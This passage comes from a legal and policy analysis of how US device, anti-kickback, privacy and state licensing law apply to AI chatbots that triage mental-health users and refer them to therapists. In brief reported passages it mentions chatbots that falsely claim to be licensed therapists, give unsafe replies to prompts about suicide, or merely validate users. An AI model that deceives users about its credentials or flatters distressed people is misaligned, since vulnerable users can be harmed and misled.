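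The court decisions that the FDA collected in the same notice show that judges usually infer a product's intended use from the circumstances of its sale. A maker of latex gloves told a court in Puerto Rico that it did not intend them for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use. A shop in Minnesota sold synthetic drugs as incense and potpourri, with a warning against human consumption, although it knew that customers bought them to consume. In another case the defendants allegedly sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, and the judge thought the lack of any label might strengthen the case against them.

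In all of these cases, the unadvertised use accounted for nearly all of the business. Most of ChatGPT's weekly users, by contrast, don't ask about health, and only some of those who do rely on it for mental health support. A court that looked at proportions would probably call ChatGPT a general-purpose product that some people use medically, but one that looked at absolute numbers might give more weight to the tens of millions of people who use it that way, far more than any glove maker or head shop supplied. None of the cases the FDA described in detail involved a product with both a huge ordinary use and a large medical use, so it is hard to say which approach a court would take.

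The FDA conceded that a maker's claims may matter more when a product has no therapeutic or physiological effect of its own, which helps OpenAI. Its example was honey, which became a drug in a 1963 case because the seller promoted it as a panacea. The FDA contrasted this with products that contain an active ingredient, which it can regulate even if the seller claims nothing. ChatGPT looks more like honey in this respect, because without any health claims it is software that produces text. Critics would answer that a chatbot's trained ability to judge urgency is its active ingredient, which is an argument more about design than about use.

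Lower courts have looked beyond makers' claims for decades, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether the FDA may do so. In its 2000 decision on tobacco, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the majority declined to decide the point, and only the four dissenting justices accepted the agency's reading. OpenAI would probably also raise a free speech objection. The FDA answers that the government may use a company's words as evidence of what it intends, as prosecutors do in criminal cases. That argument works for OpenAI's advertising but may work less well for the chatbot's replies, which are the product itself rather than statements about it.

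### What the design shows

Design is firmer ground for the critics than use. The FDA added the words "design or composition" to the regulation in 2021 over industry objections, and the Federal Register notice gives examples. One is a stent that a maker has sized for a different use from the one it claims. Another is a product with a name like "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on a particular organ. (The word "Health" in OpenAI's product name is suggestive in the same way, but much vaguer.)

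In each example the maker put something in. Martin and Peile rely mainly on something that OpenAI left out, a barrier against medical questions. But nearly every product lacks a barrier against some misuse, and on their reasoning a search engine would be a device too. The FDA's account of locked software gives them some support. When the agency assesses a device, it may not review a function that the maker has built in but locked, and the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. So it matters which functions users can reach, and chatbot companies use guardrails to limit this.

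OpenAI's use of physicians' advice on urgency and its tests for appropriate escalation are better evidence, because they are deliberate work on a clinical task. This work is more like sizing a stent than like failing to block a question.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that these are safety measures. It knows that people in distress will use ChatGPT whatever it advises, and it tries to keep them from harm. The FDA takes a similar view of warnings about authorised drugs. If a firm learns that doctors are prescribing its drug for an unapproved purpose and sends them specific safety warnings, the agency would not treat the warnings as evidence that the firm intends that purpose. Showing the 988 number to someone who mentions suicide is quite close to such a warning, but telling one sleepless, hopeless user to get help tonight and another to book an appointment next week is further from it, because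 the chatbot has to judge each person's condition first.

Together, the critics' two points about design would count against a company whether it left out guardrails or added a careful system for assessing who is in danger. Only a chatbot that refuses to discuss symptoms at all would avoid both objections.

### Whether improving access is a medical purpose

For the November 2025 meeting of its outside advisers, the FDA defined digital mental health medical devices as digital products or functions meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing psychiatric illness, "including uses that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals". On a first reading, a chatbot that only lists therapists seems to meet this definition because it helps people reach one, so nobody would need to prove that it assesses anyone.

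The sentence can be read in two ways. "Including" might add a new purpose to the list, so that improving access would count by itself. Or it might only describe some members of the group, so that a product intended to treat or diagnose remains in the group when it also connects patients with professionals. The first, broader reading makes some sense, because getting a depressed person to a therapist helps treat the depression.

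But the narrow reading is much more likely. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), written after the meeting, changed the wording to "including those with uses that increase" access. "Those" can only refer to the products the sentence has just described, which already have a psychiatric purpose. The committee also listed triage by symptoms and better access to support phone lines among the probable benefits of a hypothetical therapy device, which fits the narrow reading. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), which contains the original definition, broadly divides these devices into therapeutics and diagnostics, and a tool that only finds a therapist is neither. The broad reading would also contradict the FDA's list of software that is not a device, which includes tools for finding nearby doctors. And the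 agency offered the definition for one meeting, in a paper with no legal force, so the definition could not have widened the statute.

Improving access is therefore not enough by itself. It adds something only when the product already has a purpose of treating or diagnosing.

The same paper describes diagnostics in a way that is more useful to the critics. The FDA called them devices intended to contribute to the "assessment, evaluation, monitoring, or diagnosis of a patient", and said that patients themselves may use and interpret the results. Triage is assessment in the ordinary sense. The description is a little circular, since it sorts products that are already devices, but it shows that the FDA's idea of diagnosis doesn't require a chatbot to name an illness. Of the six routing functions, only triage and the detection that comes before an alert to a third person fit this description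 well. Listing providers, giving out a crisis number and booking an appointment don't fit it, and recommending a named clinician would fit only if the choice depended on the user's symptoms.

### One device function in a chatbot that does everything

Martin and Peile write in the Petrie-Flom Center article that if one function of ChatGPT Health has a diagnostic purpose, the FDA may bring the product under its authority. But under section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may not regulate a product's non-device software functions as devices just because another function is a device. When it judges the safety and effectiveness of the device function, it may still assess how the other functions affect that function.

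Separating a product's medical functions from its other functions works well for a phone that also runs a heart monitor, but less well for a chatbot, where the same model writes cover letters and judges whether someone is in danger. Commercial chatbots have memory, selectable personalities and user-written instructions, and companies update them often, which Stanford HAI says makes their behaviour nearly impossible to predict. A personality setting that makes a chatbot more agreeable is not a medical function, but it could make the chatbot quicker to accept a user's assurance that they are fine. If the FDA made full use of its power to assess how other functions affect the medical one, a review of triage could cover much of the ordinary product.

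Customised personas raise a different problem, because a platform may disclaim any medical purpose while a persona's name indicates one. Users have built a "CounselorGPT" on ChatGPT and a "Trauma Therapist" on the companion platform Character.AI. Under the regulation on intended use, a distributor or seller who intends a product for a use other than its maker's must supply suitable labelling. Applied to chatbots, this rule would place the duty on whoever wrote the persona, who may be a hobbyist unaware of device law. A regulator would probably prefer to pursue the platform, but would then have to show that the platform knew about the persona and kept offering it.

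### What the FDA has done

The FDA has so far avoided general-purpose chatbots. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened its November 2025 meeting by saying that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead considered products that companies openly offer for psychiatric conditions. By then the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

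Its advisers considered a series of hypothetical products. The first was a language model that a clinician prescribes as therapy to an adult with major depression. The committee saw benefits in this, including shorter waits and earlier notice that a patient needs more intensive care. It asked for trials that compare the device with something better than a waiting list and count the danger signs the device misses. It also asked for evaluation to begin under a clinician's supervision. The committee said patients should have a plan agreed with their clinician in case symptoms get worse, and developers could consider a one-tap button for reaching help.

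The FDA then asked about selling the product without a prescription, letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and finally extending it to several conditions related to sadness, for people who have seen no clinician. The members thought each of these was riskier than the prescription version, and that the last was the riskiest. Diagnosing a user means ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they did not believe AI could do this reliably. They were judging the AI of late 2025, and models have improved since. The members were even more wary about children and adolescents, and strongly uncomfortable with any non-prescription use by them.

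The last of these hypothetical users, who is sad, undiagnosed and using the software alone, is much like a person who asks ChatGPT to help find a therapist. The comparison isn't exact, because the committee had in mind a product that goes on to treat the user. But triage also depends on judging severity and noticing suicidal thoughts, so the committee's main concerns still apply. Its safeguards apply less easily, since most of them assume a prescribing clinician.

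Several public speakers tried to bring general-purpose products back into the discussion. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Dr Ong of the University of Texas at Austin presented evidence of unsafe replies to prompts about suicide and delusions, and asked the FDA to act on chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, a charity, called the line between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the company behind the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks of low-risk products. The FDA minutes record no decision on these points, and an advisory committee has no power to make one.

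The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also left open which functions are devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the FDA's 26 questions into risk, evaluation before launch, monitoring afterwards, files on the underlying models, and AI that acts by itself. Hall Render adds that the FDA did not address whether its existing statutory authority would cover the approaches it describes. The FDA (2026) took comments on the paper until 19 October. Its officials seem to regard a general-purpose model mainly as something other companies build into their devices, since the executive summary for the 2025 meeting refers to foundation models "that may not themselves be medical devices".

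The FDA cites warning letters to show that it looks beyond a seller's claims, but most of these letters concern products with hidden drugs, such as supplements that contain the active ingredient of an erectile dysfunction pill. Martin and Peile cite no warning letter to a chatbot company, though they had every reason to cite one, and they describe health chatbots as products that the FDA leaves unregulated.

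Even if the argument about intended use succeeded, the agency would not have to change this, because it weighs risk when it decides whether to act. It oversees device software whose failure could endanger a patient, and a chatbot that tells a suicidal person to wait a week would seem to qualify. But it does not apply that oversight to simple symptom checklists that advise people when to see a doctor, and it has not announced whether it would apply it to a chatbot's triage.

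## The view that a chatbot that sends users to clinicians is a referral service

Device law is mainly about whether a product's medical judgement is safe, while referral law mainly restricts payment for referrals and doesn't require proof that a particular referral was bad. A chatbot could therefore judge every user's condition correctly and still be part of a crime if the therapist it suggested had paid for the suggestion.

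On this view a chatbot already does a referral service's job, since it takes a person who wants care, works out what kind, and offers a name or a booking. Clinics and therapy platforms also have good reason to pay for that. *Should you build a ChatGPT app?*, an article in The Hemingway Report, a newsletter for mental health businesses, says large therapy platforms spend tens of millions of dollars a year on finding clients. The article was written just after OpenAI first let other companies place apps inside ChatGPT, and it predicted that the new channel would be free at first, with paid promotion some way off.

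This approach leaves a gap because most of these laws apply only to paid referrals. They would not cover showing someone the 988 number, for example, because no one earns a fee for it. A chatbot that earned nothing from referrals could send every suicidal user to the wrong place without breaking these laws.

### The federal kickback law and its exception for referral services

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and wilfully pay or receive anything of value in return for referring a person for care that a federal health programme pays for, even in part. These programmes include Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The text, in the Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs*, also covers payment for "arranging for or recommending"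 such care, so a chatbot company could not avoid the statute by calling its referrals recommendations. Both the payer and the recipient risk a fine of up to $100,000 and up to ten years in prison, even if they did not know that the statute existed. Courts have applied it wherever one purpose of a payment was to induce referrals, even if the payment had other purposes.

Regulators have written exceptions, known as safe harbours, for arrangements they consider harmless. One is for referral services. Under the eCFR's *§ 1001.952 Exceptions*, a service qualifies if it meets four standards:

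1. It admits every clinician who meets its qualifications.
2. It charges all of them equally, and the fee reflects only the cost of running the service, whatever the volume or value of federally funded referrals.
3. It does not dictate how they treat the people it refers, although it may require normal or reduced prices.
4. It tells each person how it chose its group of clinicians, how it picked this one, whether the clinician paid, how the service and the group are related, and what would get a clinician removed.

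This would suit a medical society that runs a telephone line at cost, but a company that wants to profit from referrals fails the second standard. The fourth standard requires the service to keep a written record of the disclosures, signed by either the person seeking the referral or the individual who made the disclosures. A chatbot is not an individual, so the user would have to sign, and in the hard cases the user is exhausted and frightened. The company would also have to explain how its model picked one therapist over another, which its engineers may not know.

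### What the inspector general told Zocdoc

Zocdoc, the appointment marketplace that Google has connected to Gemini, doesn't fit the safe harbour either. Its dealings with the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS-OIG) are the closest thing to a precedent for a chatbot that makes money from bookings.

Zocdoc originally charged clinicians a flat subscription. Its chief executive considered this a barrier for many of them, so in some states the company switched to a lower subscription plus a fee for each new patient. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate*, Zocdoc then disabled booking for people who identified themselves as Medicare or Medicaid patients, except in states where it still charged the flat fee. It asked the inspector general whether it could turn booking back on for these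 patients.

HHS-OIG replied in September 2019 with *Advisory Opinion 19-04*. It found that the fees fell within the kickback statute, because Zocdoc would be arranging federally funded care in return for money, but it decided not to impose sanctions because the risk of fraud was low. *OIG Advisory Opinion Permits Charging Per-Click and Per-Booking Fees*, from the law firm Manatt, sets out the reasons. Zocdoc fixed its fees in advance from an independent valuation, and they did not depend on the patient's insurance. Payment did not affect where a clinician appeared in the results. Zocdoc provided no medical care, had no affiliation with anyone who did, and recommended no particular clinician. Users came to Zocdoc of their own accord, and it labelled its advertisements and told users that clinicians paid to appear.

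Zocdoc went back to the inspector general in 2023, having dropped the subscription and let clinicians cap their monthly spending. Clinicians who hit the cap disappeared from search results until the next month. Zocdoc proposed to keep them visible to Medicare and Medicaid patients, and to anyone who had not given an insurer, with a note that they might still take patients who contacted them directly. In HHS-OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04* (2023), the office again declined to impose sanctions, but it gave a warning that is relevant to AI. Zocdoc's ranking software weighs more than 180 criteria and learns from users' clicks, and under the proposal it would also learn from how often users engaged with capped clinicians. The office warned that the software might routinely push those clinicians down the list. That would break Zocdoc's assurance that payment did not affect the order, even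 if nobody at the company intended it.

These opinions protect less than they seem to, because each applies only to the company that requested it and the office accepted Zocdoc's description of its business without checking it. By 2023 the office had learned that Zocdoc's practice may have differed from its 2019 description, in which case the first opinion would not apply.

Sisselman, a doctor on the platform, brought a whistleblower suit over the booking fees in 2022, arguing that Zocdoc had withheld how it calculated them. Venable's *Defense-Friendly Anti-Kickback Statute and False Claims Act Marketing and Advertising Decisions* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court in New York upheld the suit's dismissal in April 2025. The court found that Zocdoc lacked the guilty knowledge the law requires because it had relied on the two opinions. The order is not binding precedent, and a chatbot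 company with no opinion of its own would not have that defence.

### Laws that apply whoever pays the bill

The Anti-Kickback Statute does not cover private insurance or cash, but other laws do. The Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018 extends a similar ban to any health care benefit programme, including private ones. According to the text on FindLaw, it applies only to referrals to recovery homes, laboratories, and licensed non-hospital facilities that treat substance use. The maximum penalty for each offence is a $200,000 fine and ten years in prison. A psychotherapist in private practice who treats depression would usually fall outside the Act, but an outpatient addiction clinic would not.

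In a Californian laboratory case, Mark Schena paid marketers a percentage of the revenue they brought in from blood tests for allergies, and had them make false claims about the tests to doctors who knew little about allergies. An appeals court upheld the convictions in July 2025, according to Sauer, Duva and Vickery's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's argument against Supreme Court review. The court held that the act can cover payments to marketers who have no power to order a test. It also held that paying marketers a percentage does not violate the act by itself, but does when the payer directs them to mislead doctors. If an addiction clinic paid a chatbot company a percentage, and the chatbot exaggerated the clinic's success rate without the clinic directing it to, I would not assume that Schena's case settles whether the clinic violated the act.

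State law is less uniform and in places much stricter. Fee-splitting laws limit when a clinician can share a patient's fee with someone who did not provide the care, and patient-brokering laws restrict payment for patients more generally. New York bans providers of substance use services from paying for referrals, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 32.06*. Florida's Patient Brokering Act covers health care providers in general, whoever pays the bill.

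New York goes further and bans for-profit medical referral businesses. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 4500* gives the legislature's reasons, including that these businesses had shared fees with doctors and hospitals and had been "giving medical advice by telephone to persons seeking referrals". The same complaint about advice could be made of a chatbot. Section 4501, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Medical referral service businesses prohibited*, forbids anyone to run for profit a business that "in whole or in part" includes referring or recommending people to a physician, dentist, hospital, "health related facility" or dispensary. Charging for the referral creates a presumption that the business is for profit. New York also forbids its doctors to agree to accept patients from an out-of-state service that the ban would cover, so basing the company in California would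 not help.

Read literally, the ban could cover any commercial chatbot that recommends a psychiatrist, even without a referral fee, because a for-profit business runs it. It could also cover a newspaper's list of the best doctors. I doubt a court would go that far, and Zocdoc has operated from New York for years. The list of destinations is also odd. It includes psychiatrists, because they are physicians, but not psychologists or clinical social workers, so the ban might cover a referral for medication but not one for talking therapy.

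California's licensing scheme for referral agencies, which begins at section 1400 of the Health and Safety Code, is a much smaller obstacle because it covers agencies that are paid to refer people to nursing homes and similar facilities. The greater concern for therapists is section 650 of the Business and Professions Code, which bars licensed professionals from paying or accepting compensation for patient referrals. Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) shows the core of the rule, which applies regardless of who insures the patient. A therapist who pays a chatbot company for referrals is therefore at risk, whatever happens to the company.

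The California Legislature (2016) made an exception for advertising. A payment to an advertiser is not a referral fee if the advertiser "does not itself recommend, endorse, or otherwise select" a professional and the fee is in proportion to the advertiser's service. Since January 2022, another exception has covered internet services that advertise clinicians and book appointments. Hooper Lundy's *California Statutory Amendment Provides Anti-Kickback Carve Out for Healthcare Provider Directory* notes that a service loses this protection if it recommends or endorses a specific provider to the patient. In California, then, when therapists pay, listing five of them has different legal consequences from telling the user which one to choose.

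### Three fees and three ways of paying

Suppose the sleepless user who wants a therapist lives in California, and the chatbot company could charge therapists $40 a month for a listing, $60 for each new patient who books, or 20% of the fee for the first session.

| Invented fee | Patient has Medicaid | Patient has private insurance | Patient pays cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 a month for a listing | Anti-Kickback Statute, though the exception for service contracts may fit; section 650 | Section 650: lawful as advertising if the chatbot recommends nobody | Same as private insurance |
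| $60 for each new booking | Anti-Kickback Statute, with no safe harbour; Zocdoc avoided sanctions because of its safeguards; section 650 | Section 650: lawful if the fee matches the service and the chatbot recommends nobody | Same as private insurance |
| 20% of the first session | Anti-Kickback Statute, and the fee rises with the federal money; section 650 | Section 650: hard to defend as the price of advertising, because the fee depends on the therapist's price | Same as private insurance |

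The service-contract exception requires a signed written agreement of at least a year, with pay set in advance at market value and without regard to federally funded referrals. A fixed listing fee can meet those terms, but a booking fee grows with the number of referrals. Morgan Lewis' *OIG Approves Per-Click Marketing Arrangement Involving Online Healthcare Directory* (2023) explains that fees per click or per booking have always drawn closer scrutiny than fixed ones.

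The last two columns match because section 650 does not distinguish insured patients from those who pay cash. They would differ if the user had also mentioned drinking every night and the chatbot had sent them to an outpatient addiction clinic. The 2018 recovery act would then cover the privately insured patient, while only state law would still apply to the cash patient. A patient insured through the federal employees' health programme belongs in the middle column because Congress left that programme out of the kickback statute.

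The three fees also give the company different incentives. With a 20% share, a therapist who charges $200 earns the company $40 and one who charges $120 earns it $24, so the company gains when the user pays more. With the booking fee, the company earns $60 from either therapist, so it gains from any booking. With the monthly fee, the company earns nothing extra from this user's choice, but a free community clinic that never paid for a listing might not appear.

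Under any of these payment arrangements, a chatbot company earns nothing by sending a user to a crisis line. Zocdoc's safeguards keep money from affecting the order in which it lists clinicians, which is enough for Zocdoc because its users have already decided to see one. A chatbot may also influence whether a person books an appointment for Thursday or calls 988 tonight, and neutral ranking doesn't prevent bias in that choice. I think this is the most serious financial conflict of interest for chatbots in mental health care, and referral law hardly addresses it.

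### A doctor-finder that chatbots can call

Chatbots can make paid referrals without a network of their own. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can use a tool called Vital Care Finder during a conversation to look up doctors by specialty, location and insurance plan. The tool shows a map of matches in the chat. According to Vital's sales page for health systems, *Win new patients searching on ChatGPT & Claude*, the tool is often suggested automatically when someone asks for a doctor.

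Every US provider gets a free basic profile, built from public data, that may also show competing doctors. A paid "enhanced" profile adds online booking or a fax connection, photographs, a biography and prices. Vital says the paid version "stands out for more business". The ranking factors it names include insurance, language, ratings and the conditions a doctor treats, but not payment. Still, a user who wants help soon will probably prefer a doctor with a photograph and a booking button to one with only an address, so clinicians can pay for an advantage even if payment doesn't affect their ranking.

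It is harder to say who made the referral when two companies are involved. Vital's software picks the doctors, and the chatbot's model writes the sentence that introduces them. Vital might present ten doctors neutrally, and the model might add that the first looks like an excellent fit. A paying clinician could then lose the protection of California's exception because of a sentence that neither Vital nor the clinician wrote. The model may also omit a "sponsored" label shown in the tool's display when it summarises the results in its own words.

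Mortgage law has dealt with a similar problem. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an advisory opinion, *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X); Digital Mortgage Comparison-Shopping Platforms*, on how the federal ban on referral fees in home lending applies to comparison websites that collect money from lenders. Orrick's *CFPB's RESPA Advisory Addresses Online Mortgage-Comparison Platforms* (2023) reports that the bureau objected to sites implying that "featured" lenders had earned their place when they had paid for it. The bureau also rejected the excuse that a complex algorithm had produced the ranking, because operators should know whether their platform is neutral. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, and the opinion never applied to health care, so the opinion is useful for its reasoning but not as legal authority. Lawyers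 at ArentFox Schiff similarly warn that if a health technology algorithm favours clinicians who have a financial relationship with its owner, an investigator could infer an unlawful kickback.

A therapist network of the kind OpenAI once considered building would make neutrality even harder. eMHIC thought inclusion would imply a professional endorsement from a leading AI company, which it saw as attractive to therapists. If therapists also paid to join, inclusion would look a lot like a paid recommendation.

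### Licences, directories and private data

A chatbot that books video therapy must know which state the user is in, because the therapist must be licensed there. Someone who lives in New Jersey but is staying with a parent in Ohio for a month may need a different therapist during that time. Referrals may also be inaccurate. Since 2022 the federal No Surprises Act has required health insurers to check their provider directories at least every 90 days, but that duty does not apply to a chatbot company that repeats directory information. Negligence law determines whether a user could sue over a careless referral.

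Sending information along with the patient helps the therapist, who may learn about the insomnia and the hopelessness before the first session. It also moves some of the most sensitive things a person can write from one company to another. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to clinicians, insurers and the firms that work for them. It usually doesn't cover a chatbot company that deals with the public on its own behalf, so HIPAA may protect a summary of the conversation in the therapist's files but not in the chatbot company's. Vital matches people to doctors with what it calls a "health fingerprint", which can include age, diagnoses, medications and hospital discharge papers.

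The case of BetterHelp, which sells online therapy, shows the privacy risk in matching people with therapists. Customers were matched after filling in a questionnaire about their mental health. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that the company had promised to keep this information private and had then passed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Even the email addresses were revealing, because most people who gave one to BetterHelp were looking for therapy. Without admitting wrongdoing, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went towards refunds, and the FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

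Even when a chatbot company sends a summary to a therapist at the user's request, the choice of fee affects the user's privacy. To collect $60 for a booking, the company has to know that this person booked a therapist, and probably whether they cancelled, since Zocdoc waives its fee if either side cancels within 24 hours of booking. A flat listing fee, which also carries less risk under kickback law, doesn't require that record, so it leaves less information about who sought mental health care.

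### The comparison with a search engine

Companies can reasonably reply that search engines have shown advertisements for therapists and clinics for decades, and charge by the click, but are not usually called referral services. A user who asks a chatbot for a therapist is doing much the same thing as one who types the request into a search box.

A recent criminal case supports this reply. Mark Sorensen's company distributed orthopaedic braces, and Medicare paid for many of them. Marketing firms advertised the braces online, and sales agents faxed pre-filled prescriptions to the doctors of people who responded. The marketing firms received part of the proceeds, based on the number of leads each produced. A jury convicted Sorensen under the kickback statute, but a federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the conviction in April 2025. It held that the payments were lawful compensation for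 advertising because the advertisers were not doctors and had no informal power over medical decisions. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Clarifies the Bounds of Anti-Kickback Statute Elements* (2025) reads the ruling to mean that advertising cannot be a prohibited referral at all.

But in Sorensen's case a doctor had to sign the order for an advertised brace, and Venable notes that doctors declined 80% of the orders. Someone who books a therapist through a chatbot usually needs no doctor's signature, so the only check is the user's own judgement, which may be poor at the time. The court also left room to treat people with informal influence over medical decisions differently. A search engine has little such influence, but a chatbot may have a good deal, at least over users who have confided in it for months or become emotionally attached to it.

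Several of the inspector general's reasons for trusting Zocdoc are similarly weaker when applied to chatbots. The office worried about "white coat" marketing, in which a patient buys something because a trusted professional recommended it, and found no such danger in a directory. ChatGPT is not a licensed professional, but people tell it things they would not tell their doctor, so they may trust its recommendations in a similar way. Amazon would have a more basic difficulty, since its Health AI assistant can send patients to a clinic chain that Amazon owns. The office also called Zocdoc's advertising essentially passive, because users had to start the search themselves. The Hemingway Report predicts that most mental health apps in ChatGPT will depend on "introductions", in which the chatbot detects a need and suggests an app that the user never searched for. This is closer to active selling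 than to a list of search results, because the suggestion is based on what the user has said.

The comparison is strongest for a chatbot that acts like a directory: it shows several therapists in a fixed panel, marks the ones who paid, and comments on none of them. But the user can always type "which one would you pick?", so a company that takes money from therapists would have to train its chatbot not to answer, or to answer only from information that no therapist could pay to improve.

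## The view that mental health care belongs to licensed professionals

Referral law, which limits how a chatbot company can earn money from therapists, does not cover a chatbot that does the therapist's work itself, but licensing law does. Every US state reserves the diagnosis and treatment of mental disorders for people it has licensed, so on this view a chatbot that does either is an unlicensed practitioner, however good it is. In November 2026, Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* listed Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These states' laws are strict about products sold as therapy, and some are also strict about the software therapists use, but they mostly miss the general-purpose chatbots that far more people talk to.

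### Why a licence

The usual reason for licensing a profession is that customers can't tell good work from bad. This applies well to therapy, because a client whose therapist agrees with everything they say may feel better after each session while getting steadily worse. Joy Alafia, who heads the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, raised this concern about chatbots in a press release from Senator Padilla's office, warning that they may "simply provide validation" where a therapist would give guidance.

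*Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults in which 13% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful, but users might also give high ratings to a chatbot that only flattered them, so these ratings don't show that the advice was good.

Licensing also gives patients somewhere to complain, because a board can bar a bad counsellor from practising. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, told the public not to treat chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. The association has also cautioned that AI is not equipped to handle suicidal thoughts (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

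States can already act through their licensing boards, whereas the FDA has not regulated general-purpose chatbots. Aldhalimi wants a federal framework for consumer protection and devices, but accepts that federal action can't displace the states' authority over clinical practice.

The motives include protecting professionals' jobs as well as patients. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the stated aims of the Illinois law include "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. Steve Padilla, the California senator behind a similar bill, also argued that it would keep professionals from being replaced, and associations of psychologists and therapists sponsored the bill. These associations may be right about safety, but their members could also gain from keeping a competitor out, so their assurances are weaker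 evidence than their arguments.

### What the states forbid

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises the newer laws, and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) compares several of them for an app company. The main alternative is Utah's approach, which regulates these chatbots without banning them.

| State | What the law forbids or requires | In force |
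|---|---|---|
| Utah | No ban; a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health information | May 2025 |
| Nevada | Claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offering one "specifically programmed" to do so | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 |
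| Vermont | AI delivering mental health services independently | June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and some uses of AI by therapists | June 2026 (Moen) or January 2027 (Becker's) |

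Tennessee's law restricts only what a company can claim, so it doesn't really belong in a count of bans on AI therapy. Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, but Ruder's list leaves Idaho out.

The maximum penalty per violation is $15,000 in Nevada, $10,000 in Illinois, $5,000 in Tennessee and $2,500 in Utah, where a court can add up to $5,000. Maine treats a breach as an unfair trade practice. Moen reports that private individuals can also sue in Tennessee. These sums are trivial for OpenAI or Google unless a regulator counts every conversation as a separate violation, and the Illinois and Nevada acts don't define how to count violations.

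Utah's law deals most directly with referring people to care. It covers chatbots that hold the kind of confidential conversation a person would have with a therapist, and that a reasonable user would take to be offering therapy. It exempts software that only directs people to a human therapist, as Lopopolo (2026) explains in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*. A chatbot that also spent an hour discussing the user's marriage would not qualify for that exemption, though the law might still not cover it if a reasonable user would not take it to be offering therapy.

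Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is less clear about routing patients to care. Clinicians may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but the act's examples of permitted uses don't include screening, triage or referral, and it otherwise forbids clinicians to use AI in providing care directly to a patient. Another clause forbids AI companies to indicate that a user may talk to a chatbot "in order to obtain professional mental or behavioral health care". The legislature presumably meant care from the chatbot. Read literally, though, the clause would also apply to a company that advertised booking a licensed therapist through its chatbot, even though that is one of the safest services a chatbot could offer.

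### The sleepless user in Chicago

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* is the model for the stricter laws, and Moen describes Rhode Island's law as nearly a copy. Suppose the sleepless user who wants a therapist lives in Chicago and is writing to ChatGPT.

Section 20(a) forbids individuals and companies from providing therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Showing the 988 number or a list of therapists probably isn't such a service, since it only directs people to one. Asking about suicidal thoughts and then deciding whether someone needs help tonight or an appointment next week is closer to diagnosis. Read literally, "improve" would cover a few kind sentences and some advice about sleep, but it would also cover a yoga class, so a court would look for a limit.

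The act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. OpenAI can truthfully say that it doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy. It's less clear whether a reply that a model writes for one person counts as "materials", because the word suggests books and worksheets. The exemption for peer support won't help OpenAI, since it requires individuals with lived experience of mental illness or of recovery from substance use.

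Suppose the user sends the same message to a chatbot on the website of a Chicago counselling practice. Section 20(b) binds the practice's licensed professionals, who may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". They also may not let it hold therapeutic communication with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The act lists "identifying and organizing external resources or referrals" among the tasks that AI may do to support a professional who takes full responsibility for it. So the practice's chatbot could help find a therapist with room for new patients, but it probably couldn't check whether the person asking was suicidal. The practice might argue that a stranger on its website isn't yet a client. That would help with the rule on communication but not the one on detecting mental states, which isn't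 limited to clients.

The section 20(b) rules apply only to a licensed professional's use of AI, though summaries of the act, including Lopopolo's, often present them as limits on AI in general. Illinois therefore restricts AI triage most tightly when a clinician is answerable for the software, and leaves its legal status uncertain when nobody is. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so, as Aldhalimi notes, a psychologist and a psychiatrist treating the same patient face different liability for using the same tool.

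### Why ChatGPT may fall outside these laws

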